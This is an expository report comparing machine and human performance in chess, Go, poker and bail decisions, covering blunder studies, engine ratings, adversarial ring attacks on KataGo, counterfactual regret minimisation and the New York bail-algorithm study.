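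Their measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, someone who picks at random blunders with probability b ÷ n. Real players do much better. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits their behaviour well:

blunder rate = b ÷ (c × (n − b) + b)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to pick any given safe move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With ten legal moves, the formula gives these rates:

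| Blunders among ten legal moves | Random choice | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

In the hardest row, amateurs choose a safe move 62.5% of the time, top players 91.7%, and a computer with a tablebase 100%. Top players therefore fall short of perfect play by 78% less than amateurs do (29.2 ÷ 37.5). This somewhat overstates the top players' advantage, because many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

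Skill is usually measured by Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's results. The difference d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point advantage gives about 0.91. Most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000, and very few people have ever passed 2800.

Higher-rated players blundered less, but the difficulty of the position mattered more. Among amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised errors more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Time mattered little until about ten seconds remained on the clock, after which blunders rose sharply. Stronger players also improved proportionally more with extra time. People who spent longer on a move blundered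 more often, presumably because hard positions take longer.

To compare the three influences, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, on a set where exactly half of the decisions were blunders. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their results were:

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time remaining | 53% |
| Players' ratings | 55% |
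| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| All three | 75% |

Skill still matters. When the researchers compared decisions in the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders 62% of the time. Small differences in blunder rate also add up over a game. A player who blunders on 1% of moves has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, compared with 45% for a player who blunders on 2%.

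In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. The researchers don't have an explanation, but the blunders in their examples can't have been clever gambles, because the player gave up a forced win.

### Scoring whole games with an engine

No tablebase covers the opening or middle game, so researchers use an engine, a program that plays chess and evaluates positions. They usually choose Stockfish, which is free and far stronger than any person. It evaluates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If a move by White lowers White's evaluation from +0.50 to +0.20 pawns, the move loses 30 centipawns. Researchers average these losses over a game to measure a player's accuracy.

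A fixed loss doesn't always cost the same, however. Dropping from +9 to +8 still leaves an easy win, while dropping from 0 to −1 can lose the game. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, a set of course notes, therefore uses a scaled error that depends on the value of the position. For the September 2024 Chess Olympiad, with Stockfish 16 as the yardstick, the notes fit a straight line:

average scaled error = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × Elo rating

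The line puts club players and grandmasters on one scale, and can be extended to a modest engine:

| Player | Rating | Average error per move, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Club player | 1600 | 0.18 |
| Strong club player | 2000 | 0.13 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 0.08 |
| One of the world's best | 2800 | 0.04 |
| Engine | 3100 | 0.01 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and according to the notes, this measure is reliable only up to a rating of about 3100. The line reaches zero at about 3186, well below the ratings of today's best engines. A player rated 3186 may still make mistakes, but Stockfish can no longer detect them at the settings used.

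Ismail (2023) met the same problem when he compared grandmasters with engines in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*. He measures error in expected points lost per game, where a win is worth one point. Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 in his world championship games, Garry Kasparov 0.52 and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, 1.3. Stockfish's average across its versions was −0.14. A negative loss would be impossible if moves were measured against perfect play, but Stockfish often chose moves that the engine used to evaluate them had undervalued.

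Human scores contain the same kind of error, but it is harder to spot. A person's move can count as a mistake when it is better than the engine's, and an idea that both miss doesn't count as a mistake at all. Engines still miss things. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate.

Another bias comes from assuming that both sides will continue to play like engines. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, notes that two positions can have the same evaluation when one is straightforward and the other demands near-perfect play. A player may therefore do well to choose a slightly worse move that is harder for the opponent to answer. In Ismail's wider set of elite games, Bobby Fischer lost more expected points per game than Carlsen, 0.75 against 0.66.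 Ismail's overall score, which also counts results, nevertheless rates them equally, and Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared people's moves with those of an engine of similar strength and found that departing from the engine's choice could improve results.

### What more computation buys

A full search gains only about two turns of look-ahead from a thousandfold increase in computing power. Modern engines look further ahead by skipping most lines of play, so the depth they report is nominal. In *Useful data*, a collection of tests from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 17 searched about 631,000 positions to reach a nominal depth of 20 turns from the starting position, and 6.3 million to reach 30. The ten extra turns took ten times as much computation, whereas a full search would need 35¹⁰ times as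 much.

The same collection measures how much extra computation improves results. An older Stockfish with eight minutes a game played 1,000 games against a copy of itself with one minute, both with a little extra time for each move. The version with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost 5, a gain of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. Increasing the time eightfold from ten seconds a game added about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. If those figures carry over to Stockfish 17, ten more turns of nominal depth would add very roughly 240 to 430 points, with the lower figure applying to slower games.

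Better software can replace a lot of hardware. At the slower of two speeds, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it, though the versions were released only about three years apart. Judging positions well also reduces the need to search. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) recounts that in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, though AlphaZero did far more calculation on each one.

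Gains look smaller at the top partly because of draws. In the match where one copy had eight times as long, that copy won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, and the draws pulled its rating advantage down to 218 points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has long worked on chess programs, discusses rating engines by wins and losses alone in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021). By that measure, the advantage is 400 × log₁₀(561 ÷ 5), or about 820 points. Testers can also start games from openings that favour one side, so fewer end in draws. This raised Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 from 72 points to 164.

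Draws make ratings a poor guide to how much engines are still improving, but they give some indication of how close engines are to perfect play. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then an engine that draws has got the best result it could force, and a stronger opponent can no longer show that the engine's moves led to a worse one.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, a rating of 3665 at its slowest time limit. That is 272 points above the 2018 version, compared with a gap of 424 points at the fastest limit. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion of tests on another engine, one contributor extrapolated that extra time would stop helping at a rating of around 3700 to 3800, when every game would be a draw.

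Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, according to *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024). If perfect play would earn a rating of 3800, Carlsen fell 918 points short, and Stockfish, rated 783 points above him, has closed 85% of that gap. If perfect play would earn 3700, Stockfish has closed 96%. These figures are very rough, because human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players and the rating for perfect play is a forum member's guess.

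There is better evidence that engines play close to perfectly in endings with few pieces, where perfect play is known. Access to six-piece tablebases used to add about 15 Elo to Stockfish's rating. By version 15 it added fewer than 3, and a 50,000-game test in Jouni and syzygy's *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) found no measurable benefit. Stockfish may still make errors in these endings, but they rarely change the result of a game.

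### The gap measured in pieces

Odds games give a more concrete measure of the gap between human and machine play than ratings do. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and the handicap grows until the match is even. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) has special versions for odds games, trained and tuned to play on from positions that should be lost.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's result |
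|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 6 wins, 4 draws, no losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Players averaging 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
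| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 20–14 |

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had also lost a knight-odds match 14–2 at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

In the most recent completed challenge, in March 2026, Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela took one or two seconds a move. The prize was $300 for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, who is rated over 2700 at blitz, won it. Another challenge, with Leela missing both knights, began on 21 March.

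People do much better with time to think. Liang won none of his ten fast games at knight odds, but he won one and drew three of the four slower games (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin had full tournament time and an extra knight against Leela, and he led 4–3 with one game to go (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

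The rook-odds games at 90 minutes were played in November 2025 at a club in Jerusalem, with prize money and precautions against cheating. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that people played about 600 Elo points better against Leela at this speed than at blitz. Even so, nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. The project estimates that at tournament speed, Leela is evenly matched with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight, and with an international master rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook. It values the knight at about three times the pawn in front of the king's bishop, and the rook at about four times that pawn.

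These matches also show a limit of tablebases as an ideal. In a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so a tablebase gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Against a person, some moves have a much higher expected utility because they are more likely to provoke an error. Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. The size of the handicap it can give therefore measures its skill at beating people, which is related to how close it is to perfect play but not the same.

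### Human-machine teams

Chess programs that beat experts can also help them. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers caught tactical errors for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

For some years, a person with an engine was stronger than the engine alone. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and at comparing the programs' answers. Engines were then about as strong as the best people but had different weaknesses, so human judgement could still improve their play.

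That advantage shrank as engines improved. Suppose that a person overrules the engine, gaining half a point when right and losing half a point when wrong. If she is right with probability q, then

average gain = ½ × q − ½ × (1 − q) = q − ½

A person working with an engine improves its play only if she is right more than half the time when her choice of move differs from the engine's. That was plausible in 2005, but it is much harder with an engine rated hundreds of points above her. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, most games at the top now end in draws. Decisive games still occur in the earlier rounds, so how people choose openings or use their engines may still matter. At normal playing speeds, there is little reason to expect a person to improve on Stockfish's moves.

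An expert using a chess engine now plays nearly the same as the engine alone, so the pair is of little use as a human baseline. Engine help is still valuable to human players, which is why tournament organizers worry about cheating. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) estimates that a player rated about 1500 who gets a little engine help at a well-chosen moment could average about 0.63 points a game against an equal opponent.

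### Why chess suits machines

Chess has fixed rules, full information and an agreed score, so an engine can work out the position after a twenty-move line as exactly as after one move.

Chess programs can also practice extensively with little risk. Leela's odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025, and their losses harmed no one.

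## Go and poker: beating every human without playing perfectly

Chess engines are far stronger than people and, in simple endings, close to perfect, but a program can be stronger than people without being close to perfect. Programs have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, yet a leading Go program lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. For one form of poker, researchers have calculated how far a program's strategy is from perfect, which nobody can do for Go.

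### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random moves and the rules of the game.

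AlphaGo Zero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries out possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far, but gives some attention to moves it has rarely tried. The two parts improve each other:

1. The program plays against itself, simulating 1,600 continuations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
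2. The search usually settles on better moves than the network first suggested.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves still.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so search provides much of the program's strength.

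No human Go player has ever had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Someone with that rating would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. This estimate is rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating is based on games against other programs.

"Ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

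### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman program

KataGo, a free program that learned Go in much the same way, was the strongest one available to the public when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo and predicted its replies with KataGo's own network. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass.

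The first adversary played against KataGo without search and got it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had used. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

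Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best people, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Raising the search to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate only to 72% over 50 games. At that setting, each move takes over an hour even on a good home computer.

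The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. As in rock-paper-scissors, none of the three beats both of the others.

People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained on, but people have used the attack to beat both and seem to have understood the idea well enough to adapt it.

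KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training produced new ones that won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later versions of KataGo. They also built a version of their own that went through nine rounds of attack and defence. These are the results for ring attacks:

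| KataGo's defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
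| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each defence in the table failed against a freshly trained adversary, but the results don't rank the defences because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the computation that went into the version it attacked. Another adversary used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

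KataGo misjudges something that a novice can learn to spot. To test whether the design of its network was to blame, Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-strength program with a different design, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that misjudge the same positions in the same way, so neither side punishes the error. Wang and colleagues think that much more training against adversaries might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much computation to be practical, because beating the version that had practised on ring positions took more computation for the same win rate than beating versions without that practice. The evidence from Tseng and colleagues is mixed. When the program searched little, an adversary learned to exploit their nine-round version sooner than the original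 adversary had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo, but the nine-round version was harder to attack when it searched a lot.

This flaw hardly matters to someone reviewing an ordinary game. But KataGo can be terrible against opponents who look for its weaknesses, even though it can be excellent against ordinary ones, so how close it comes to bounded optimality depends on whom it plays.

### Professionals learned from the programs

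Go programs have also made people better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of a human move, in percentage points, was then

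decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97.

The average quality of human Go moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. After accounting for differences between players and between move numbers, Shin and colleagues found that ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points. Novel moves, defined as the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before, had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones. They improved by 1.11 points, which almost closed the gap.

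Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if improvements of 0.60 percentage points per move simply add up, they come to about 18 percentage points of winning chance by KataGo's estimate. A separate study by Choi and colleagues, described in *Computers and chess masters*, found that moves improved by about two points in under two years, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

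Memorising the programs' moves can't account for all of the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and that these moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games no longer matched any sequence on record.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This natural experiment helps rule out other causes of the improvement, which a before-and-after comparison can't do.

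I would trust the direction of this result more than its exact size, because KataGo is the judge and similar programs were the teachers.

Players who adopted a program's habits would score higher when that program judged their moves, even where the habits were mistaken. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have agreed with such programs much more often since 2017. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than people in ordinary games that most of this increase probably reflects real improvement.

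The human baseline therefore changes over time. Suppose professionals score 95, a program scores 99 and the ceiling is 100. The program then removes 4 ÷ 5 = 80% of the human shortfall. If professionals study the program and reach 97, the same program removes only 2 ÷ 3 = 67% of the shortfall. The percentage falls even though the program is no worse, because some of its benefit now shows up in the human score.

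### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to throw paper, which earns

½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25 points a game

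So her exploitability is 0.25. If she throws each with probability ⅓, no strategy beats her on average, so her exploitability is zero. This mix is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy.

A strategy can do better than equilibrium play against real opponents and still be as exploitable as possible. Suppose a crowd playing rock-paper-scissors throws scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each. Someone who always throws rock averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game against this crowd, while the equilibrium player averages zero. But an opponent who noticed the pattern would beat the rock player every game, so her exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

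For Go, researchers can only find a minimum for a program's exploitability, because calculating the exact figure would require a perfect opponent, which nobody has. If a win counts as 1 and the players alternate colours, perfect play earns at least ½ a game on average. KataGo at 4,096 visits averaged 0.027 against the ring adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

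### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to be unpredictable. If a player bets only with excellent hands, her opponents will fold when she bets. She has to bluff sometimes, but not too often. How often she should bluff in a given situation depends on what she would have done with other cards.

The standard method for working out these frequencies is counterfactual regret minimisation. The name uses "regret" in a slightly different sense from the rest of this report: here it is what an action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average. The method works like this:

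1. Start with a strategy that chooses at random in every situation.
2. Play a hand against a copy of the same program.
3. At each decision, calculate what every available action would have earned, given how both sides currently play.
4. Subtract the current strategy's average earnings from each of those figures, and add the results to a running total for each action.
5. Next time, choose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.
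6. Repeat many times, and average the strategies used along the way.

Take rock-paper-scissors as an example. The program starts with probability ⅓ on each throw, and its opponent throws paper. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors 1, while the program's mixture averaged 0, so the totals are −1, 0 and 1. Only scissors has a positive total, so the program throws scissors next, and the opponent throws rock. The program earns −1, while rock would have earned 0 and paper 1. Adding the differences of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors makes the totals 0, 2 and 1, so the program next plays paper with probability ⅔ and scissors with probability ⅓.

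In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep fluctuating. This happens because each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so eventually neither could have done noticeably better by sticking to some other strategy throughout.

### A poker game that is essentially solved

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported that a faster version of this method had "essentially weakly solved" it. A game is weakly solved when there is a known strategy that, played from the start, does at least as well as perfect play guarantees. The word "essentially" is there because the strategy falls short of perfect, though by too little for a lifetime of play to reliably reveal.

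The game has about 14 trillion distinct decision situations, even after removing equivalent ones. The calculation ran on 200 computers for 68.5 days. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 big blinds per thousand hands, which is how much it would lose on average to a perfect opponent. A big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.

Suppose this opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands and an expected profit of about 60,000 big blinds. Because of luck, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, which grows to 5 × √61,000,000, or about 39,000, for the lifetime total. The perfect opponent would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

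Beating people required much less than near-perfect play. Polaris, an earlier program, narrowly defeated professionals in 2008. Many programs of that period were highly exploitable, yet they lost to Cepheus only slowly, because Cepheus isn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Match results alone would have made these programs look much closer to perfect than they were.

Nobody can use exploitability to calculate what share of the human shortfall Cepheus removes, because that would require a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, and no such record exists.

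### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points in the two-player game to about 10¹⁶¹. To make this manageable, Brown and Sandholm's (2017) program Libratus first solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. During play, it re-solved the later part of each hand in more detail. Overnight, it worked out responses to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and its plan covered poorly.

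Two years later Pluribus, by the same researchers, took on the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server, at a cost of about $144. Both programs beat professionals:

| Match | Hands | Program's average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
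| One Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 48 (standard error 25) |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 32 (standard error 15) |

The evidence for Libratus is stronger than the evidence for Pluribus. Libratus beat each of its four opponents, and a margin as large as its own would arise by luck in about one in 5,000 matches between equals. Pluribus's margin over five professionals was slightly less than two standard errors. In the other format, its lead over Darren Elias was statistically significant, but its lead over Chris Ferguson was not.

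These margins don't measure how exploitable either program is. Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady results over 12 days as a sign that the professionals couldn't find a weakness. That is some evidence, but Go players used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its blind spot. Brown and Sandholm themselves note that people learned to beat programs for the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2 after more experience against them.

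A change that improves a strategy's results against one opponent can make it easier for others to exploit. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely chosen actions from Libratus's basic strategy, it did better against an older program that didn't adapt. But it also became more predictable, so a cleverer opponent could have exploited it.

### What equilibrium play leaves out

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. That guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players. When one player makes a mistake, the money can go to a third player instead of the one who is playing well.

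Players may also choose different equilibria. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium, such as 0°, 120° and 240°, or 40°, 160° and 280°. If Ann takes 0° from the first and Ben takes 40° from the second, they end up only 40° apart, although each has chosen a position from an equilibrium. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because strategies taken from different equilibria always form another equilibrium.

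Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with more players, but the Lemonade Stand problem would remain even with unlimited computation. Brown and Sandholm concluded that their goal in six-player poker should simply be to beat strong human players consistently. Pluribus can therefore be compared with humans, but there is no agreed standard of ideal play to measure it against.

Even with two players, equilibrium play is the safest strategy and not always the most profitable. Against the player who throws rock half the time, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing, while always throwing paper earns 0.25 a game. The danger is that she notices and switches to scissors, which costs the paper player 1 point a game. If q is the probability that she has switched, then

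expected gain from paper = 0.25 × (1 − q) − 1 × q

This is positive when q is below 0.2. Someone fairly sure that his opponent hasn't noticed should throw paper, because the ideal decision depends on what he knows about her habits.

Libratus and Pluribus mostly passed up such profits. Libratus used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, not to exploit their mistakes, and Pluribus played a fixed strategy against everyone. Both still profited when opponents made errors in complicated situations, but less than a player who had identified those errors would have. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that, outside small games, programs needed to see too many hands to match people at exploiting opponents' mistakes.

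## Bail decisions: judges compared with a prediction algorithm

Bail decisions are harder to score than poker matches, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Researchers have still studied bail closely, because American courts make millions of these decisions a year and the law specifies what judges should predict. Their work builds on much older research comparing experts with formulas.

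### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The experts read a person's file and formed an opinion, while the formulas used the same facts, entered by a clerk. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

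Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 such comparisons and reached the same conclusion in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of studies and experts did in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

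Experts did better in the meta-analysis than is sometimes claimed. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* repeats a common summary in which experts come out ahead in no more than 5% of studies, slightly below the meta-analysis's range. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice if it costs less than the expert.

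Experience didn't close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This casts some doubt on the idea that a judge learns a lot from seeing the defendant in court. People seem to be good at collecting relevant facts and worse at combining them.

Even the crude formulas that Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, studied in 1979 lose little by giving every predictor equal weight. Suppose the best formula gives one predictor a weight of 0.6 and another 0.3, where the two are on the same scale and unrelated to each other. The correlation between its scores and those of a lazy formula with equal weights is

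(0.6 + 0.3) ÷ (√2 × √(0.6² + 0.3²)) ≈ 0.95

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Choosing the right predictors and using them consistently does most of the work.

*Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a modern descendant of this idea that predicts missed court dates. A computer picks a few good predictors, fits weights to them, and rounds the weights to whole numbers. This produces a table of points that a judge can add up in her head. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, has over 130 variables, which its makers don't disclose.

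### Bias and noise

Consistency matters because experts make two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, such as a tendency to overestimate everyone's risk. Noise is the scatter of judgements that ought to agree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the distinction in their 2021 book *Noise*. If noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

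Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, and three judges estimate it at 20%, 30% and 40%. Their errors are 0, 10 and 20 points, so their average error, or bias, is 10 points. The mean squared error is (0² + 10² + 20²) ÷ 3 ≈ 167, of which 100 comes from bias (10²) and the other 67 from noise.

Bail decisions are noisy between judges because some are stricter than others, or strict about different things. There is also noise within a judge, who may treat the same file differently on another day. A fixed formula has neither kind of noise because it gives the same file the same score every time. It can still be biased, in the same direction in every case.

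Psychologists have known since about 1970 that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements often predicts better than the expert does. It does better because it applies her rule consistently.

### The New York study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a prediction algorithm. The data covered 758,027 cases between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the study's main figures for "crime" refer to missed court dates.

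The program uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the program the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. They trained it on released defendants and tested it on other cases.

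Judges released many defendants whom the algorithm rated as very risky. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court, almost four times the average rate for released defendants.

The program might still do worse than judges on some defendants, because researchers observe outcomes only for the people judges released. They call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 50 of them came with family and seem to take the hearing seriously, so she releases them, and five miss court. A program trained on the released defendants would predict a 10% risk for all 100. If 40% of the others would have missed court, releasing them based on that prediction would be a mistake that researchers couldn't detect from the data.

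Researchers can look up what happened when a judge released someone the program would have jailed, but they have no outcome to look up when the program would release someone the judge jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues exploited this asymmetry, along with the fact that court schedules assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In an invented example with 1,000 defendants for each group of judges, the comparison works like this:

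1. Lenient judges release 900 people, of whom 140 miss court.
2. Strict judges release 800 people, of whom 116 miss court. Jailing another 100 has prevented 24 missed dates.
3. The program starts from the lenient judges' 900 and jails the 100 it rates riskiest. Of these, 42 missed court, so 98 missed dates remain.

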